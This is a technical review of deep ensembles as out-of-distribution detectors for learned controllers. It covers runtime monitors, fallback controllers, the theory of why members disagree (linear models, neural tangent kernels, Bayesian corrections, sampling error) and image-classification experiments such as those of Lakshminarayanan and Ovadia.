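# Deep ensembles for out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical control, and what they cost to run

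## How deep ensembles flag unfamiliar inputs to a controller

A deep ensemble is a set of M neural networks, called members, that share the same design. Engineers train the members separately on the same task, starting each from different random weights, and combine their outputs into one prediction. The members usually produce similar outputs on inputs that resemble the training data, but their outputs may diverge on unfamiliar inputs. A controller can use the spread of these outputs, called disagreement, as a signal to slow down, stop or hand over control.

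*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) illustrates why a controller might need such a signal. In its simulations, a neural network used camera images to estimate the sideways position and heading error of an aircraft taxiing down a runway, and a tracking controller steered by those estimates. All the training images came from clear mornings. Each of the 20 runs began in clear weather, and rain started after 20 seconds. The estimates degraded immediately, but the controller kept steering by them, and the aircraft ended up off the runway in every run. The estimates included no measure of their reliability, so the controller received bad ones in the same form as good ones.

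### What makes an input unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, unlike an in-distribution one, comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is imprecise. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have no agreed definition, and describes two ways of looking at the problem.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct output stays the same, as when a drone's vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a drone's actuators slowly wear out and a learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. An ensemble can miss a concept shift because disagreement among its members depends only on the input and their fixed weights. If the actuators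 wear out but the inputs look the same as before, the members' predictions will still agree, even though they are no longer correct.

The other way is to ask where a particular model is competent, whatever the distribution. A model can fail on a rare input even when nothing has shifted, because the training set hardly covered it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make the same point with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Safety engineers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim safe operation. A Chinese road sign lies outside this detector's domain. But the model may also never have learned a European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images, even though that sign lies inside the domain. A monitor that caught only foreign signs would therefore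 miss some of the inputs on which the detector is likely to fail.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data. It should not respond to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the thing being predicted and would remain even with more data. For example, a car's pedestrian predictor may have no training examples of a person on stilts, so the detector should flag one. It should not flag someone who hesitates at the kerb, because that person might or might not step out, and even a predictor trained on a million such cases could not predict which.

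In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, however, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the type of model and the inputs it receives. For example, a predictor that also receives the direction of the pedestrian's gaze might explain some of the variation that looked like noise.

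### Monitors, thresholds and fallback controllers

A system needs other components to act on a disagreement score. A runtime monitor scores each input or prediction during operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fallback controller, simpler and more cautious than the normal one, then takes over.

Fallback controllers vary widely. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, switch a walking humanoid robot to a balancing policy. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* describes a power grid controller that switches from a learned agent to a conventional optimisation routine. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out escalating responses for a robot with no admissible action left: brake to a safe stop, reverse to the last state with a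 safe option, plan again with more candidate actions, and finally ask a human to take control.

The fallback is not always safe. A delivery drone that stops relying on its camera could land, but it might land in a tree or on a road. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues' controller for the taxiing problem and a simulated quadrotor plans ahead at every step. It keeps the vehicle within reach of a region where it can remain safe without the camera, altering the normal route slightly if necessary.

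Setting the threshold also requires data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses held-out states in which the agent does markedly worse than a reference policy, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen small fraction of those critical states score below it. The guarantee covers only states like those in the calibration set, which limits its value for a monitor meant to catch unexpected states.

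Researchers mostly compare detectors with two numbers:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It requires no threshold.
- **FPR95** is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

The FPR95 is closer to what an operator would notice. A monitor that checks 50 inputs a second with an FPR95 of 5% would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms a second on familiar inputs, even though 5% may look low in a table. A controller cannot hand over control that often, so its designers would have to lower the monitor's sensitivity or wait for several alarms in a row, and either would delay the response to a real problem.

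Neither number shows whether the whole system became safer. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* asks for the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only through constant stopping is not useful. The humanoid trials show why. With a walking policy that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and no pushes, the simulated robot fell in 35.0% of trials without the monitor and 10.6% with it, but the monitor intervened in 93.3% of trials. (That monitor took its uncertainty score from a cheaper method than an ensemble.)

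### The standard recipe

The usual way to build a deep ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It has few steps:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Create M networks with random starting weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the full dataset, shuffled in its own random order. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
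4. Optionally, add adversarial examples to the training: copies of the training inputs shifted slightly (by 1% of the input range) in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Average the members' predicted distributions with equal weights.

A scoring rule measures how well a predicted probability distribution matches what happened. Its expected score is $S(p,q)$ when the prediction is $p$ and the true distribution is $q$, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if no prediction scores higher on average than the true distribution, so that $S(p,q) \le S(q,q)$, with equality only when $p = q$. The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers already use meets this condition, so classification needs no change.

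Regression does. A network that outputs a single number and minimises its squared error has no way to express doubt. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead give each network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and minimise

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A larger variance raises the first term and shrinks the error penalty in the second. For a given mean, the best value of $\sigma^2(x)$ is the average squared error at that input. The network therefore learns roughly how noisy its target is in each region the training data cover.

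Most older ensemble methods train each member on a different resample of the data, a technique called bagging. Each resample draws N items at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N items, so some items repeat and others are left out. A given item appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as N grows, so each member misses more than a third of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. They argue that deep networks generally perform better with more data and do not need resampling to differ from one another. The loss has many local optima, so random starting weights and data order were enough to produce useful variety.

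Using five networks is a compromise. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but ten networks only lowered it to 18.7%.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the effects of learned variance and ensembling on a toy problem with 20 training points, drawn from the curve $y = x^3$ with added noise of standard deviation 3. They compared five ordinary networks trained on squared error, whose spread was the only measure of uncertainty, with networks that learned a variance. The learned variance gave better uncertainty estimates, even with a single network. Combining five such networks improved the estimates further, especially far from the training points, where no data constrain the learned variance but the networks' differing predictions widen the uncertainty estimate.

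Raw spread was also too small on real data. On a dataset for predicting the release year of songs, intervals meant to contain 80% of the test observations contained only 20% when their width came from the spread of five networks trained with squared error. In control, it is common to train several plain networks and use their spread, but this spread is not a reliable error bar in metres or degrees. It can still be useful for detection, which depends on unfamiliar inputs scoring higher than familiar ones. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged.

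### Disagreement between numbers

When the members each output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the combined prediction has mean $\mu_*$, the average of the $\mu_m$, and variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The first sum on the right is the average of the members' variances, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the members' means, which measures their disagreement and represents epistemic uncertainty.

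An ensemble might have three members that each output a steering command from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). On a familiar stretch of road they output 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.008. On an unfamiliar stretch they output −0.30, 0.05 and 0.40. The standard deviation is about 0.29, some 35 times larger, but the mean is 0.05, an ordinary command to drive nearly straight ahead. A controller that received only the mean could not detect that the members disagreed.

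A single network with a learned variance can also trigger a fallback, as in *PROOF* (2026), where a legged robot reverts to walking without vision when the predicted variance is high. The paper treats this variance as a proxy for epistemic unreliability, although in an ensemble it would be part of the average member variance. The training loss rewards high variance wherever the depth image is ambiguous or corrupted, so the network can learn to flag the kinds of corruption it meets in training. Disagreement between ensemble members does not, at least in principle, require examples of the failure in advance.

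### Disagreement between class probabilities

For a classifier, such as one that decides whether an obstacle is present, the usual score is mutual information. It rests on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

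$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The subtraction removes the doubt that each member already expresses by itself. What remains is the part due to differences between them. Four ensembles of four members each, all with the same average prediction of 50/50, show how much the average can hide:

| Members' probabilities for "obstacle" | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
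|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row the members agree that the image is ambiguous, while in the bottom row each is certain but they contradict each other. The entropy of the average does not distinguish these cases, although it is a common OOD score and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it in their image tests.

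Gillis and Trappenberg report a known criticism of mutual information, that it can understate epistemic uncertainty when members give vague but distinct predictions. In the 60/40 row, for example, the members favour different classes, but the score is still close to zero. Some alternatives compare members pair by pair, but the computation they need grows with the square of M, and the survey does not identify the best one.

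### Where the ensemble sits in the control system

Most autonomous systems pass information through a chain of components, and designers can put an ensemble at several points along it. The meaning of disagreement among the ensemble's members depends on where the ensemble is placed.

In **perception**, the members estimate the state of the world from the same sensor data, and the monitor measures how much their estimates differ. For the taxiing aircraft, this would be the spread in estimated runway position. Such a monitor detects problems close to their source, though it may also react to differences that don't affect the task.

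In a **predictor of other agents**, the ensemble members forecast what nearby people or vehicles will do. Hesitating pedestrians are a persistent problem, because a good predictor's members should all give uncertain forecasts for them without disagreeing with each other.

In an ensemble of dynamics models, each member predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed command. A planner can therefore compare several commands before executing any of them, and reject those for which the members' predictions differ widely.

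When the ensemble members are **value functions**, they estimate how well things will turn out from the present state. Feng and colleagues trained networks to estimate how close a system will come to a safe target state under its fallback policy. For the humanoid, the target is to be standing still and upright within three seconds. In two simpler simulated systems, a point moving in a plane and a car with a fixed forward speed, they used the standard deviation of three such networks' estimates as one of their uncertainty scores. Disagreement among the networks indicates uncertainty about whether the fallback would still work.

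Finally, the members can be copies of the **policy** itself, as in the steering example, so that their outputs are commands. These members can disagree even when the input is familiar. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two members may have learned different but equally good routes. Averaging their commands does not help, because the mean of left and right may steer the car straight into the obstacle. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a related problem with generative policies, which sample their actions from a distribution. Successive samples can differ greatly, which makes failures harder to detect.

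### The baseline and its price

Deep ensembles have for years been the baseline, the standard method that new detectors must beat. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered theirs as a strong baseline, and Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning. They add that much of the apparent advantage comes with M times the training computation for an ensemble of M networks, and they recommend comparing methods at equal computation where possible. The baseline status reflects custom and past benchmarks, most of them on images, so it does not establish that disagreement among the networks will flag unfamiliar inputs in a given control system.

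A plain ensemble of M networks requires M times the training, storage and computation per prediction of a single network. With the default of five members, a controller must complete five forward passes (evaluations of a network on an input) for each prediction instead of one. Parallel hardware can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

A controller must finish all its computation within the control period, which is the time between two commands. At 50 commands a second, the rate of the simulated humanoid, the period is 20 milliseconds. If a network takes 3 milliseconds to run, five runs in sequence would leave 5 milliseconds for everything else. If it takes 5 milliseconds, five runs would take 25 and exceed the period. The choice of which network to ensemble therefore affects computing time as well as what disagreement among the copies indicates. Five copies of a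 small value network may fit within the period when five copies of a large image network do not.

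## Theory of when networks trained on the same data disagree

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. For linear models, a few lines of algebra give the exact contribution of the starting weights to the disagreement between members.

### A linear model with more weights than data

Consider a model that predicts $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and has more weights than training examples, so that many different weight vectors fit the data perfectly. With training inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by

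$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

Every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore move $w$ only within their span, which is the set of all such sums. It never changes $w_0^\perp$, the part of the starting weights $w_0$ at right angles to that span. Gradient descent ends at

$$w_\infty = w_{\min} + w_0^\perp,$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that reproduces the labels. All members share $w_{\min}$, but each has its own $w_0^\perp$. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the variance of the members' predictions at $x$ is

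$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = s^2\, \lVert x^\perp \rVert^2,$$

where $x^\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training inputs.

For example, a model might predict the current drawn by a robot's motor from its speed and its load. The only training input is (1, 0), a speed of 1 with no load, and its label is 2. Training sets the speed weight to 2 in every member and leaves the load weight at its random starting value.

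| Input (speed, load) | Members' predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 plus a random load weight | $s^2$ |
| (100, 0) | 200 | 0 |

The members disagree at (1, 1) because the data contain nothing about loads, so the warning requires no example of a loaded robot.

At (100, 0), however, the members agree exactly, although the speed is a hundred times any in the training data. Disagreement depends on whether the data determine the prediction, given the form of the model, and they can fully determine it even for an input far from the data. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) make the related point that, when the reward is linear, a score based on how densely the data cover an input does not match the uncertainty about the reward there.

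Whether agreement at (100, 0) is a fault depends on the motor. If the current rises in proportion to speed, 200 is correct and an alarm would be false. If the current levels off at high speed, every member makes the same error, because none of these linear models can represent a curve, and the controller receives no warning.

The formula also shows that the size of the disagreement is partly arbitrary. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights quadruples the variance between the networks' predictions, even when the data and the fit stay the same. This is another reason to calibrate the alarm threshold on data.

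### From linear models to wide networks

Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but very wide ones are nearly linear in their weights during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that as the width goes to infinity, gradient descent moves a network $f(x,\theta)$ as if it were its own first-order approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

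$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$ now replaces the input $x$ used in the linear model. The result is exact only at infinite width, though Lee and colleagues found close agreement in networks of practical size.

The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of these gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0).$$

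It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$. At infinite width the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to split a fully trained network into two terms. With training inputs $X$, labels $Y$, squared-error loss and an untrained network $f_0$,

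$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y + \left[\, f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X) \,\right].$$

The first term is identical in every member. The bracket is the member's random initial output at $x$ minus the correction that training on $X$ makes at $x$. At a training input, the correction cancels the initial output and the bracket is zero. At an input whose gradient is nearly orthogonal to the training gradients, most of the random output remains and the members disagree. In the linear model, where $\Theta(x,x') = x \cdot x'$, the bracket is again $w_0 \cdot x^\perp$.

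The kernel therefore determines which inputs count as familiar. In the infinite-width limit, it depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the variances of its initial weights, none of which reflects how dangerous an input is to the controller.

Real networks can also have the blind spot at (100, 0). If a network uses ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and has no bias terms, multiplying its input by 100 multiplies its output by 100. Every member that fits the label 2 at (1, 0) must therefore predict 200 at (100, 0), whatever its width or starting weights. Bias terms allow the members to disagree there, but don't guarantee that they will disagree enough to be useful.

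Networks of finite width also differ because each random start gives a slightly different kernel. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the variance due to the random starting output from the variance due to the random kernel. The variance from the starting output remains at infinite width, but the variance from the kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/width. In a two-dimensional toy problem with 300 networks, the variance from the starting output followed the distance to the training points, and the variance from the kernel followed their angle.

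These two parts can have opposite effects on detection. Kobayashi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of ten kinds of object, and then subtracted each network's random starting output. The AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.516 to 0.562, but for photographs of scenes it fell from 0.789 to 0.691. An ensemble's sensitivity therefore depends partly on details of initialisation that engineers rarely choose with detection in mind.

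### Making the spread match a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference provides a standard for how large the spread should be. It updates a prior distribution over functions with the data, and the spread of the resulting posterior represents the remaining uncertainty. The linear ensemble meets this standard if its starting weights are Gaussian and its labels contain no noise, because its members are then exact samples from the posterior.

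When labels are noisy, disagreement within an ordinary ensemble no longer matches Bayesian uncertainty. Suppose the motor's label has noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the starting weights have variance 1. The posterior variance of the speed weight is then about 0.0099. A prediction at (100, 0) multiplies any error in this weight by 100, so its posterior standard deviation is about 10, compared with about 1 at (1, 1). The Bayesian prediction is therefore much less certain at (100, 0), where the ensemble members all agree because they have fitted the same noisy label.

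Osband and colleagues correct this by giving each member its own copy of the labels with fresh noise added. Each member also includes a prior function, which is random and never changes during training. The optimiser fits the sum of the prior function and a trainable part to the noisy labels, penalising large weights in the trainable part. They prove that this procedure draws exact posterior samples in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. In the motor example, it would restore the missing warning at (100, 0).

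For deep networks, the prior function is a second, fixed random network, and the guarantee no longer holds, though the motivation remains. Osband and colleagues describe a learning agent that has never received a reward. Its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving no disagreement to prompt exploration. A failure predictor trained only on successful runs could have the same problem. With a prior function, the trainable part learns to cancel the random network at familiar inputs but is not trained to cancel it elsewhere. This adds a second network to evaluate in every member.

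A standard ensemble of wide networks does not match a Bayesian posterior, even without label noise. A trained network would be a posterior sample if the covariance of its random initial outputs were proportional to the tangent kernel. This holds in the linear model, but He and colleagues explain that in a deep network the covariance lacks the part of the kernel that comes from weights before the final layer. They add a fixed random function with this missing covariance to each member. Each trained member then becomes a posterior sample at infinite width with squared-error loss.

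He et al. also prove that the corrected ensemble's variance is at least as large as the ordinary ensemble's at every input. Compared with the corrected ensemble, ordinary deep ensembles are overconfident. But this comparison depends on the prior, and a prior that comes from a network's architecture may not describe a robot or its surroundings. He et al. accept that their result does not determine when the more cautious predictions will be better.

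They illustrate the trade-off with flight delays, training on the first 700,000 records of 2008 and testing on blocks from progressively later in the year. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the data had changed little, but their performance degraded less as the change grew. In image tests, the corrected ensembles made far fewer confident errors than standard ones when networks trained on handwritten digits received letters, but showed no clear advantage when networks trained on CIFAR-10 received house numbers. The theory doesn't cover finite-width networks or networks whose internal features change substantially during training, which may explain some of this inconsistency.

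### How much uncertainty the random starts capture

A different justification comes from frequentist statistics, which measures uncertainty by how much a prediction would change with a different sample of training data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, train classifiers on many randomly reweighted copies of the dataset, with several random seeds for each copy. They prove that the mutual information across reweighted copies approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. They then split the mutual information into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the seeds. A standard deep ensemble varies only the seeds, so it can estimate only the second part.

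In Jain and Bates's experiments, the reweighting part was smaller than the seed part, averaging 0.21 times its size for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for news articles, 0.50 for ImageNet and 0.55 for skin lesions. The ordinary ensemble's score was 83% to 94% of the seed part and ranked the test inputs similarly, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

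The proof assumes a large dataset, a model that can represent the true relation, and data that identify a single best set of weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the last two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. An overparameterized network, one with more weights than training examples, generally has many perfect fits, which is why the seeds matter. Their result is therefore better treated as evidence about relative sizes on four tasks than as a guarantee for a controller. The ratios also describe averages. If the motor example had several noisy measurements at different speeds, all without load, reweighting would reveal the uncertainty at (100, 0), but changing the seed would reveal none of it.

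A larger ensemble makes the average prediction more stable but doesn't remove the underlying disagreement between networks. One training example with a load would completely remove the disagreement at (1, 1), even though that disagreement came entirely from the seeds. Jain and Bates, by contrast, suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would.

### An objection to what the variance means

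*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) argues that the variance among overparameterized models measures something other than uncertainty. It studies random-feature models, which resemble networks with a random, fixed hidden layer and a trainable final layer. Each ensemble member has more features than training examples, starts with its trainable weights at zero, and learns the minimum-norm fit.

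Under mild conditions on the features, they prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model of infinite width. The variance among members is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right],$$

where $h$ is one member and $h_\infty$ is the infinitely wide model. In other words, disagreement measures how much the prediction at $x$ would be expected to change if the model had unlimited capacity. Abe and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern in trained image networks.

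A Bayesian reading survives in one special case. If the features are Gaussian, with $D$ features and $N$ training examples, the variance is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) multiplied by a factor that is the same for every input:

$$\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}.$$

The ensemble would then rank inputs as the Bayesian posterior does. With more realistic features, the factor can vary from input to input, so the rankings can differ. Dern and colleagues found large differences between the two variances in a one-dimensional example with six training points and 200 ReLU features. They advise caution about using ensemble variance in safety-critical settings.

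The objection depends on starting the trainable weights at zero. This removes the random starting output, which produced all the disagreement in the linear example. The remaining disagreement closely resembles the kernel part of the variance that Kobayashi and colleagues isolated, and both shrink as the width grows. Standard deep ensembles start from random outputs, so their disagreement has both components, and the argument by Dern and colleagues applies to one of them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the relative size of the components varies greatly with the architecture and the dataset.

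A different interpretation does not make the score useless. A prediction that would change with more capacity may also be one that the data do not determine, so the score may still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but the objection means that this is not guaranteed. The objection also exposes a specific failure. If every training label is zero, a minimum-norm model that starts from zero predicts zero everywhere, and so do all its copies, so they never disagree. Prior functions address this case.

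Dern and colleagues also show that an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features make similar predictions. Trained neural networks behaved similarly in their experiments on house prices. If this holds for a controller's network, one larger network could provide similar accuracy, so the reason to choose an ensemble instead would be its disagreement score.

### Whether disagreement shrinks as networks grow

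A second objection is that the disagreement between ensembles disappears as the ensembles grow, an effect Kirsch (2024) describes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Each ensemble averages its members' predictions, and by the law of large numbers, these averages get closer to one another as members are added. If individual networks have variance $v$ at some input, averages over 12 independent networks have variance $v/12$.

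Kirsch demonstrated the effect by grouping 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into increasingly large ensembles and measuring how much the ensembles disagreed. As the ensembles grew, the mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined.

The more consequential claim is the hypothesis that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages many internal units. A deep ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with little disagreement left to measure. In support, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of progressively wider networks on handwritten digits. As width increased, the ensembles' mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately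 trained ensemble. He notes that neither result proves the mechanism.

In the digit experiment, wider networks disagreed less, but their AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly because the scores shrank while keeping their order. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detection, so the outcome appears to depend on the data. Either way, an engineer who replaces a controller's network with a wider one would have to set the alarm threshold again, since scores that once exceeded it may no longer do so.

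Kirsch also connects the hypothesis to tangent-kernel theory and states that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function. The equation from He and colleagues contradicts this for standard random starts. In the infinite-width limit, every member has the same kernel, but each starts with a different random output, and training corrects only part of it. Members become identical in this limit only if their starting outputs are zero or vanishingly small.

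Architecture can also reduce disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph, tend to learn very similar functions from different starting weights. It derives a limit on their disagreement that depends on the graph's connections and on a measure of how much values may differ between neighbouring nodes.

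### Why a few members give a noisy score

All these results describe the variance over every possible random start. A controller has only M members, so it works with an estimate. If the members' outputs at an input are independent and Gaussian with true variance $\sigma^2$, their sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ satisfies

$$\frac{(M-1)\,\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{M-1}.$$

A chi-squared variable with $M-1$ degrees of freedom has mean $M-1$ and variance $2(M-1)$. Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the relative standard error of the sample variance:

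$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

The relative standard deviation of an ensemble's variance estimate is about 0.71 with five members and 0.47 with ten. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 201 members. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance estimate from infinitely wide networks follows a scaled chi-squared distribution exactly, as do the scores of random network distillation, a detector that needs less compute.

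With the default of five members, the estimated variance falls between 0.18 and 2.37 times the true value in 90% of cases. An idealised detection problem shows what this does to a monitor. Suppose the members' outputs have a true standard deviation of 1 on every familiar input and 2 on every unfamiliar one. With unlimited members, the monitor would separate them perfectly. With few members, sampling error alone produces the following results:

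| Members | Relative standard error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.32 | Over 0.99 | Under 1% |

Five members give a respectable AUROC, but a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs would also raise an alarm on 58% of familiar ones. Many real unfamiliar inputs produce far more than twice the normal disagreement, as in the earlier steering example, and five or even three members may be enough to detect them. Extra members help most with moderately unfamiliar inputs, whose true level of disagreement is close to that of familiar inputs.

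Waiting for several alarms in a row does little to reduce this error, because the same M networks score every input and successive camera frames are usually similar. Members that happen to agree on one frame will probably agree on the next. Adding members does reduce the error, though each one requires another forward pass. But even an unlimited number of members would only give a more precise measurement of the true disagreement, which is zero at (100, 0).

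## Image-classification experiments on what disagreement detects

Researchers cannot determine from theory alone how much trained networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and most experiments on the question use image classifiers. Early experiments showed that ensembles are confidently wrong less often than single networks, but these experiments mainly scored the ensemble's averaged prediction. Later experiments scored the disagreement separately and found that it explained little of the ensembles' advantage over single networks.

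### How ensembles became the baseline

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on some classes of image and tested them on others. They showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 objects to networks trained on house numbers, and ImageNet's non-dog categories to networks trained on its dogs. None of the classes a network could choose was correct for the new images, so a good classifier would spread its probability over many of them.

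As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added members to the ensemble, the entropy of its averaged prediction on letters rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off. Dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The researchers examined disagreement itself only through examples. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

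Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) later ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing ensembles of ten networks against six other methods. For the main image tests, they applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images.

They used several measures of prediction quality, including these two:

- **The Brier score** is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong class.
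- **The expected calibration error** is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

Lower is better for both. The medians across all the corrupted test sets were:

| Method | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Brier score, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
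| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out familiar data. It worked for mild corruptions but not severe ones. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of calibration error was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 with the ensemble. Dropout came close to the ensemble on some measures but used 128 forward passes per image, compared with ten for the ensemble.

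The ensemble was not the best method in every test. On rotated and shifted digits, the best was variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight, though Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty making it work on larger problems. On advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they scrambled more than 60% of the categorical inputs. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria received a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

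Ensembles of up to 50 networks improved the CIFAR-10 results further, but five networks provided most of the gain. This supported the default of M = 5 for prediction quality but did not establish how many networks a disagreement score needs.

### Different starts lead to different solutions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed an explanation for the ensemble's advantage. A network's loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of its weights, has many separate low regions called modes. In their account, each random start leads to a different mode, where the network computes a different function. Approximations to Bayesian inference that take less compute tend to explore only one mode.

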